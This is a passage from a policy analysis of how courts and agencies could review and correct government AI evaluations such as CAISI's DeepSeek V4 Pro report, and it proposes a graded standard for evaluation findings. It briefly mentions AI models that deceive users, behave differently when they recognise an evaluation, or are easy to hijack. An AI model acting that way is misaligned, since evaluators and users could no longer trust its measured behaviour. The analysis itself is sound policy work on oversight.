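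DeepSeek would be in a better position, because lost sales are an ordinary injury. It would still have to show that customers left because of CAISI's report rather than because they worried about Chinese data laws. Public-interest groups would find it harder to establish standing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) ruled in March that several organisations lacked standing to sue over environmental data tools that federal agencies had removed from their websites. A group that sued because CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations might well lose for the same reason, though it could still request specific records and sue if the government withheld them.

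Even a requester with a real injury needs a law that gives them an enforceable right. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged government advice to eat less salt. They wanted the data from a study behind the advice to check whether the benefit held for different groups. A federal appeals court in Virginia dismissed the case because the Information Quality Act gives private parties no right to information or to its correctness. Congress told OMB to write guidelines and agencies to follow them, but said nothing about courts.

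*Prime Time v. Vilsack* (2010) seemed to leave open the possibility of court challenges. A cigar maker had asked the Agriculture Department to correct the figures behind a charge on tobacco companies. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim on the narrow ground that OMB's guidelines don't cover information an agency produces while deciding an individual case. Supporters of the Act pointed out that the court had not repeated the *Salt Institute* reasoning. The court did repeat it five years later, in a dispute over air quality, and relied on it again against the World Trade Center requesters.

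The last obstacle is that courts generally review only final agency action. An action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and its decision settles someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences. A published report usually meets the first condition but not the second.

The secondhand-smoke case, *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*, shows that a report can have a lot of practical influence without meeting the second condition. In 1993 an EPA report classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco companies and growers sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina invalidated the report's central chapters. He found that the agency had selected its evidence and loosened its usual statistical test to get a significant result. Four years later an appeals court threw out his decision without deciding whether he was right about the science. The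 report had helped persuade employers and local governments to restrict smoking, but it did not itself require anyone to do anything.

CAISI's evaluations are in much the same position. A bank might drop V4 Pro after reading that it lags eight months behind, but that would be the bank's own choice, and DeepSeek could not make a court examine the benchmarks.

Denka tried to get round this by challenging the EPA's refusals instead of the assessment. Its direct attack on the 2010 assessment was too late in any case, because people have six years to sue the government. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed the challenge to the refusals as well in *United States of America v. Denka Performance Elastomer LLC et al* (2023). OMB's guidelines require agencies to make only the degree of correction that "they conclude is appropriate", and the judge found no standard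 there for deciding when a refusal was wrong. This is a serious gap in the Act, because agencies must correct poor information but can decide for themselves what needs correcting.

### When an AI evaluation would become reviewable

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit agreed to hear *Tozzi v. HHS* (2001). The Department of Health and Human Services had upgraded dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning some plastics, from a probable to a known human carcinogen on an official list. A company that sold medical products made from such a plastic sued, along with Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official. The court took the case because the listing triggered duties under other regulations and was likely to lead hospitals and local governments to buy less of the plastic. The company lost because the court found the department's reading of the evidence reasonable.

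The dioxin listing and the secondhand-smoke report were both official findings that something causes cancer. The main difference is that other rules attached consequences to the listing. The same test gives fairly clear answers for most uses of an AI evaluation:

| What the government does | Could the developer get review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI publishes a score | Probably not | No legal consequences |
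| An agency advises others to consider the score | Probably not | They remain free to ignore it |
| A regulation imposes duties on any model above a set score | Probably, of the score itself | The score triggers the duties, as the dioxin listing did |
| An agency bans a model because of the score | Yes, through the ban | The ban is final, and the score is part of the evidence for it |
| Commerce restricts exports because of the score | Only in narrow circumstances | Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act |

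The government's framework for "covered" American models would be hard to challenge in court because it is voluntary, so the government can argue that the label has no legal consequences. If Congress made the framework compulsory, the measurement behind the label would be more like the dioxin listing and easier to challenge.

A court reviewing a ban would look at the evaluation only to see whether it supports the ban. Suppose an agency banned V4 Pro from its computers because CAISI had found it easy to hijack, and DeepSeek proved that a faulty scaffold had caused the result. A judge could cancel the ban or send it back to the agency for a better explanation. If the agency had also cited the risk of sending data to China, the ban might survive on that reason alone. Either way, the faulty evaluation could stay on NIST's website, because the court would have ruled only on the ban.

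Denka eventually followed a similar route. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Chloroprene Counterclaim, Says D.C. Circuit Has Jurisdiction* (2025) reports that the Louisiana court dismissed the company's last counterclaim because Congress had assigned such disputes to the D.C. Circuit, where Denka had already challenged the 2024 emissions rule. That rule gave the company a decision that a court could review, fourteen years after the EPA published its assessment.

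The export exemption matters most for AI. Export controls are among the likeliest uses of a finding about Chinese models, and they were the tool the government used against Claude Fable 5. A company can still argue that such an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's powers, but it can't simply argue that the evidence was poor. (In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice can cancel a fine under the AI Act.)

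Judges also tend to defer to the government on security even when they have the power to review its decisions. The appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic, and the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a danger. The California judge who ruled against the parallel label deferred less. Neither case involved a model evaluation, so they don't show how a court would treat a disputed benchmark. Still, a developer that challenged a security test would have to persuade judges who are used to trusting officials on security.

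### Atrazine and the manufacture of doubt

Many environmental and public health groups would not want to make any of this easier, because they see requests for correction as a way for companies to delay an inconvenient finding for years. Their best-known example is atrazine, one of the most widely used weedkillers in the United States.

In 2002 the Berkeley biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that some male frogs developed female sex organs after exposure to atrazine at 0.1 parts per billion, one-thirtieth of the limit for American drinking water. That November, two growers' groups and the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness filed a request with the EPA. Tozzi, who ran the Center, had helped write the Information Quality Act. The groups argued that because the EPA had no validated test for hormone disruption, no finding about it could meet the Act's standards. This argument didn't require them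 to prove that atrazine was harmless to frogs.

In January 2003 the EPA decided not to regulate atrazine based on hormone effects until it had an accepted test for them. In October it allowed the weedkiller to stay on the market. The EPA had its own doubts about the early frog studies, so the request may not have been decisive, although the timing suggests it was. In 2007, after larger experiments that the manufacturer Syngenta had paid for, the EPA concluded that atrazine did not affect the frogs' sexual development. Hayes and other critics distrust those experiments.

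The evidence may therefore have been weak, as the request said. But the request's argument is still worrying, because it would have worked equally well against strong evidence of a new kind of harm. People have to notice a problem before they can standardise a test for it. AI developers could use the argument constantly, because there is no generally accepted test of whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. A company could object to any unwelcome result on that ground alone.

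There were other cases like atrazine. OMB Watch's *Docket of Data Quality Petitions* lists five industry-sponsored requests against documents that restricted logging to protect one bird species, the northern goshawk. PEER, a group that supports public employees, has also filed many requests, usually for federal scientists who think their own agencies have misused evidence. Abolishing the procedure would take it away from these scientists as well as from industry, but large companies would still have lobbyists and lawyers.

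### Making the process harder to abuse

Shorter deadlines would remove much of the benefit of stalling. An AI testing body could allow itself ten working days to check an alleged mistake in arithmetic or settings, and perhaps 45 days for a dispute about method. The requester would also need a deadline, and could not withdraw a request and refile it with a new model, as Denka did. The finding would stay in force in the meantime. But agencies face no penalty for being late. NIST missed its deadline in the World Trade Center case, and the requesters could do nothing about it. Congress could require that overdue requests go automatically to an outside reviewer, but NIST can't very credibly impose that rule on itself.

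The body should also apply a materiality test by checking whether the alleged error would change a conclusion that people rely on. The EPA did this when it calculated that Denka's model could at most halve the risk. If an error moved V4 Pro's lag by only two weeks, a short correction note would do. A mistake in GPT-5's score could matter much more, because the eight-month estimate depends on that score. The requester would have to point to something that probably made this result wrong, and the lack of a standard method would not count as an error by itself.

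Outsiders often can't show that an error is material without data that only the testing body has. It would be fairer to ask the requester only to identify a specific and plausible fault, then have the body calculate and publish its effect. But this lets a requester create a lot of work with little effort, and the body would have an obvious conflict of interest in judging which faults are plausible.

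A public docket would let other people check both sides. EPA's *RFC 21005* is a reasonable model because it has Denka's letter, the technical exhibits and the agency's reply on one page. In the earlier round, the agency also posted Kaltofen and Nachman's criticism, so readers could see that independent scientists disputed the company's account of the peer review. Requesters on an AI docket should have to disclose who paid for their analysis.

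Publicity can also help a company that only wants to create doubt. A headline saying that a finding is "under challenge" may be all it needs, even if the challenge fails two months later. The body could do a quick check that a request is complete before posting it, but it couldn't stop the company from issuing a press release on the first day.

Equal access is the hardest part to provide. Denka could pay consultants to build and rebuild a model for years, but an open-source maintainer or a small vendor may not be able to afford a single rerun of a long agent test. The testing body could rerun disputed tasks at its own expense and let every requester's expert see the same confidential logs on the same terms. It could also fund a small independent office to prepare requests for people who have found a plausible error but lack the means to prove it.

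That office would need money and staff who understand model testing, and CAISI has only $10 million a year. Without the office, most requests will probably come from developers who think a finding is too harsh. Someone who thinks CAISI was too easy on a model would have the same right to file, but would rarely have the transcripts, the computing budget or a commercial reason to spend months on the case.

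## A standard that rises with the consequences of the evaluation

Outside checks, published logs and fast corrections all cost money, and not every test needs them. A government body trying out a new benchmark can manage with good records and a colleague's review, but a finding that takes a product off the market needs much more. The 2026 proposals offer little help in deciding how much checking a test needs, because most of them are about checking AI developers and few address the government's own tests.

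### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June. A version dated three days earlier, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), has these rules on publication and review:

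- CAISI's director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to.
- Publications go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director finds that practicable and appropriate.
- CAISI can publish information that a developer provides only if the developer consents, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it.
- No government can use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.

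The text contains no outside review, right of reply or procedure for correcting errors.

The confidentiality rules could make matters worse. Logs from an unreleased American model might count as information from its developer, who could then veto their publication. The government might also be unable to use the logs as a basis for a rule that applies to that company. The text doesn't settle either point. CAISI can download DeepSeek's models without anyone's help, so neither limit would apply to its findings about them.

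The bill would also have the Commerce Secretary report to Congress every year on how American models compare with those of "foreign adversaries". Lawmakers could therefore receive an updated version of the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro each year, even if nobody outside the government had checked it.

Other proposals would create outside auditors, but for companies. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte posted in June, would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers comply with transparency rules, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

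Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards for advanced models, government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Models with dangerous capabilities would get closer oversight. This standard is also graded, but by a model's capabilities. The quality of the evidence should also depend on how officials intend to use it.

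### Proposals from outside Congress

Two proposals address the government's own testing. In the first, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June order on AI security has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the classified threshold for a "covered" model and decide which models cross it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

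*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) focuses on the developer whose model the government holds back. The government would have to give written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and specify what would end the restriction. The developer could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction, and officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a procedure for correcting mistakes, though only the developer could use it.

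A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that developers couldn't pick their own. Developers that opted in would pay fees. A similar arrangement could keep CAISI from picking its own reviewers.

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already supply the authority for rigorous evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies use or buy. But the record of those laws is discouraging. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, agencies had to set goals and measure their results, and many learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

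Researchers' proposals mostly concern records and openness. Kelly and colleagues distinguish four levels of transparency in AI trials: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI researchers to register their plans in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results. For secret tests, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sensibly proposes that anyone who can't release the materials for a rerun should explain why and keep records that others can audit.

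*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that compliance with reporting standards is voluntary, uneven and largely unaudited. Officials would have a stronger reason to comply if they had to meet a standard before using a finding.

### Three levels

The standard below is this reference's own synthesis. Its time limits are judgements that a testing body would have to try out. It has three levels:

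- **Exploratory research** tries out a method or looks for a new risk. Nobody should cite it as a verdict on a model.
- **Advisory findings** are published results that should inform policy but don't oblige anyone to do anything.
- **Decisive findings** support a binding or restrictive decision, such as a ban, an export rule or a delayed release. They include findings that lead the government to lift a restriction, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model can do at least as much harm as wrongly banning a safe one.

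The level depends on how officials use a finding, whatever the report calls itself. If an export office wants to rely on an exploratory result, the result must first meet the decisive standard. A simple test is OMB's question of whether the decision would be hard to reach without the finding. Each level adds to or tightens the duties of the level before it:

| | Exploratory | Advisory | Decisive |
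|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Model version, settings, code and full logs | A dated plan from before the test, and results for every task | Hashes of the plan, tasks and logs, lodged with an outside body |
| Disclosure | Short account of the method, known faults and a warning against policy use | All scores with uncertainty, budgets, weights and analysis code, with reasons for withholding anything | The rule that links the result to the decision, and an unclassified summary of any secret part |
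| Outside check | None | One team recalculates the main result from the logs | A team also reruns part of the test and inspects hidden tasks |
| Review | A colleague who did not work on the test | Two or three outside experts, within ten working days | A panel that the testing body did not choose, with published comments and replies |
| Developer response | Comments after publication | Five working days to correct facts before publication | 21 days, with access to the evidence |
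| Correction deadline | 60 days | Ten working days for arithmetic or settings, 45 days for method | Five working days for arithmetic or settings, 30 days for method, then 30 days for an outside appeal |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's V4 Pro report was advisory when it came out. To meet the standard, CAISI would have had to publish:

- the task-by-task results, and the code that turned them into an overall score of 800
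- the weight of each benchmark, including the seven that V4 Pro didn't take
- how many hacking challenges V4 Pro attempted, and how CAISI chose them
- GPT-5's results
- the margins of error
- the dated list of benchmarks that CAISI says it chose in advance
- the lag without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks could stay private

DeepSeek would have had five working days to point out any wrong settings while outside experts reviewed the draft. If both had received it on 1 May, CAISI could have published by 15 May, and two weeks is a short delay for an estimate measured in months.

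If the Commerce Department later wanted to base an export rule on the estimate, the finding would become decisive, and an outside team would have to inspect PortBench for faulty tasks and rerun V4 Pro on part of the suite. The rerun would be cheap. UK AISI put V4 Pro's cost at $0.28 per task on cyber tasks it reliably solved. At that rate, all 285 hacking challenges would cost about $80. Harder tasks use more tokens, but even at ten times the cost per task, the total would be about $800.

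### An urgent finding

Suppose CAISI finds that a model already on sale can break into hardened company networks without help. Waiting for a panel would be reckless, so the government should be able to restrict the model the same day.

The government can already act quickly and quietly. According to Just Security, the June order against Anthropic most likely rested on a law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, and it doesn't publish them.

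Under the graded standard, the government could postpone its duties in an emergency but not escape them:

1. On the first day, it announces which model it has restricted, the general type of capability, its legal authority and an expiry date 30 days away. The developer gets the transcripts and settings.
2. Within three working days, a second team regrades the transcripts and gives the same tasks to older models. If the older models succeed too, the finding is a poor reason to single out the new one.
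3. Within ten working days, outside reviewers report. The developer has 21 days to send a full reply.
4. The restriction ends on day 30 unless a senior official renews it in writing and publishes the reviewers' conclusion.
5. Once the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days at most, CAISI publishes the number of attempts, the budgets and the results, but leaves out anything that would help an attacker.

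The second team's check would have been due on June 17. If it had confirmed Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things, the ban might have ended almost two weeks sooner.

Because of the expiry date, officials can't keep a restriction going by doing nothing. A developer could try to outlast the restriction by refusing to cooperate until day 30, so days when the developer withholds access should not count.

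The government should also explain why it couldn't wait. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which covers how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Governments should check the scoring before adopting it, because Anthropic has an interest in how they rate jailbreaks of its models. But the criteria are sensible, and the comparison with existing tools mattered most in June.

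### A classified review before release

Ropes & Gray point out that the executive order of 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But a review of up to 30 days that delays a release, or decides which companies get early access, has the effect of a restriction. Its findings should therefore count as decisive. Different groups would get different amounts of information:

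- The public would learn which general capabilities trigger a review, how long it can last and how companies qualify as trusted partners. For each model already on sale, the government would publish the dates and outcome of its review.
- The developer would get its results, the evidence and the reasons, with narrow redactions, and would learn what change would end the restriction.
- Cleared outside reviewers would see everything, including the exact threshold and the date on which officials set it.

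De Mooy compares this with encryption. The government published the key lengths that made a product subject to export controls but kept its assessment methods secret. A threshold for hacking ability is harder to publish because, unlike a key length, which anyone can look up, hacking ability has to be measured. The government could use a simple public screen, such as the amount of computing used in training, to tell developers that they may face a review, and then apply its secret test. De Mooy accepts that training compute is a poor measure of danger, since later training that uses little computing can add capabilities without crossing the threshold.

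The outside check would have to fit within the 30 days. Liu concedes that adding an assessor takes time and resources. Cleared experts could save time by approving the secret method in advance. UK AISI would be another obvious choice, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

De Mooy would also let the developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. This would prevent officials from delaying a release through inaction, but a developer could also release a dangerous model because understaffed reviewers had not finished in time.

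### Can a small agency afford this?

Meeting the standard would take a noticeable share of CAISI's $10 million in annual funding. Computing would often be the smaller part of that cost. For example, repeating all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the Zero Energy test would cost about $2,000, at the median price of $168 a run.

Staff would cost more. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, so four checks of that depth a year would need two or three full-time staff. Most checks of decisive findings would take less work, because METR was studying how a whole company does research rather than a single test.

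The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House bill would authorise $300 million over three years. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

In the meantime, whoever wants to use a finding should pay to have it checked. If Commerce wants to base an export rule on V4 Pro's lag, its export bureau can pay to rerun the evaluation. Industry fees would be less suitable, because American companies would be paying for checks on findings about their Chinese competitors.

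CAISI would probably still complete fewer evaluations. That would be a serious loss if a missing test would have revealed a danger. An understaffed body should therefore run a test as exploratory research before it considers dropping the test.

### Avoiding the standard by silence

The most serious objection is that an agency could avoid nearly all of these duties by publishing nothing, and the administration has reportedly already told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. An agency could also call everything exploratory, much as NIST maintains that it produces no influential information. The history Ho and colleagues describe suggests that agencies that assess themselves will often choose an easy test.

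Tying the level to how an evaluation is used would close some of these gaps. If an official cited an evaluation in a speech or press release, at least the advisory duties would apply, however the report was labelled. The same would apply when a developer announces a finding in its own favour, as Anthropic did in June. Officials could not use an evaluation to justify a restriction for more than 30 days without disclosing what the standard requires.

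Officials could still act on a secret finding and give other reasons in public. A register listing every completed evaluation, with its date and level, would make this easier to notice. If the register showed that CAISI had tested a model a few days before the government banned it, as seems to have happened in June, Congress would know to ask for the result.

These duties need to be in a statute. Ho and colleagues point out that each administration can reinterpret or rescind rules that rest only on executive orders and OMB guidance. OMB replaced its 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI in 2025, though it kept much of their substance. Without a law, CAISI's leaders could also drop its promise to follow the standard. Congress could add the duties to the AI Security and Innovation Act by changing "may" publish to "shall" publish, with an exception for classified material, and by including the register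 in the annual report.

### Would challenges stall action?

If a finding stays in force while a challenge is pending, a developer already under a restriction gains nothing by prolonging the challenge. But a developer that fears a future restriction would still gain from delay. Officials should therefore be free to issue a rule while a challenge is pending, provided they answer the challenge in the rule's published record.

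Everyone who disputes the same finding could also be given the same deadline, perhaps 60 days after publication, so that the testing body can answer them together. Later challenges would need new evidence. A complaint about a method used in many evaluations would go to the experts who approved the method and wouldn't delay the next test.

Deadlines can cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues describe a Social Security plan to cut the processing time for disability claims to 215 days, partly through automation, but the plan hardly mentions how the agency will measure the accuracy of its automated tools. If Congress judged a testing body only by how fast it answered requests, the body might refuse them quickly. An outside reviewer should therefore re-examine its refusals each year. Such requests are rare even across the whole federal government, so CAISI would probably get few enough for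 the reviewer to look at every one.

Keeping a disputed finding in force is hard on a developer when the finding is wrong. A dispute over method could take 30 days and the appeal another 30, and the developer might be unable to sell its model during that time. If the testing body confirms an error that removes the basis for a restriction, the government should lift the restriction without waiting for the rest of the challenge.
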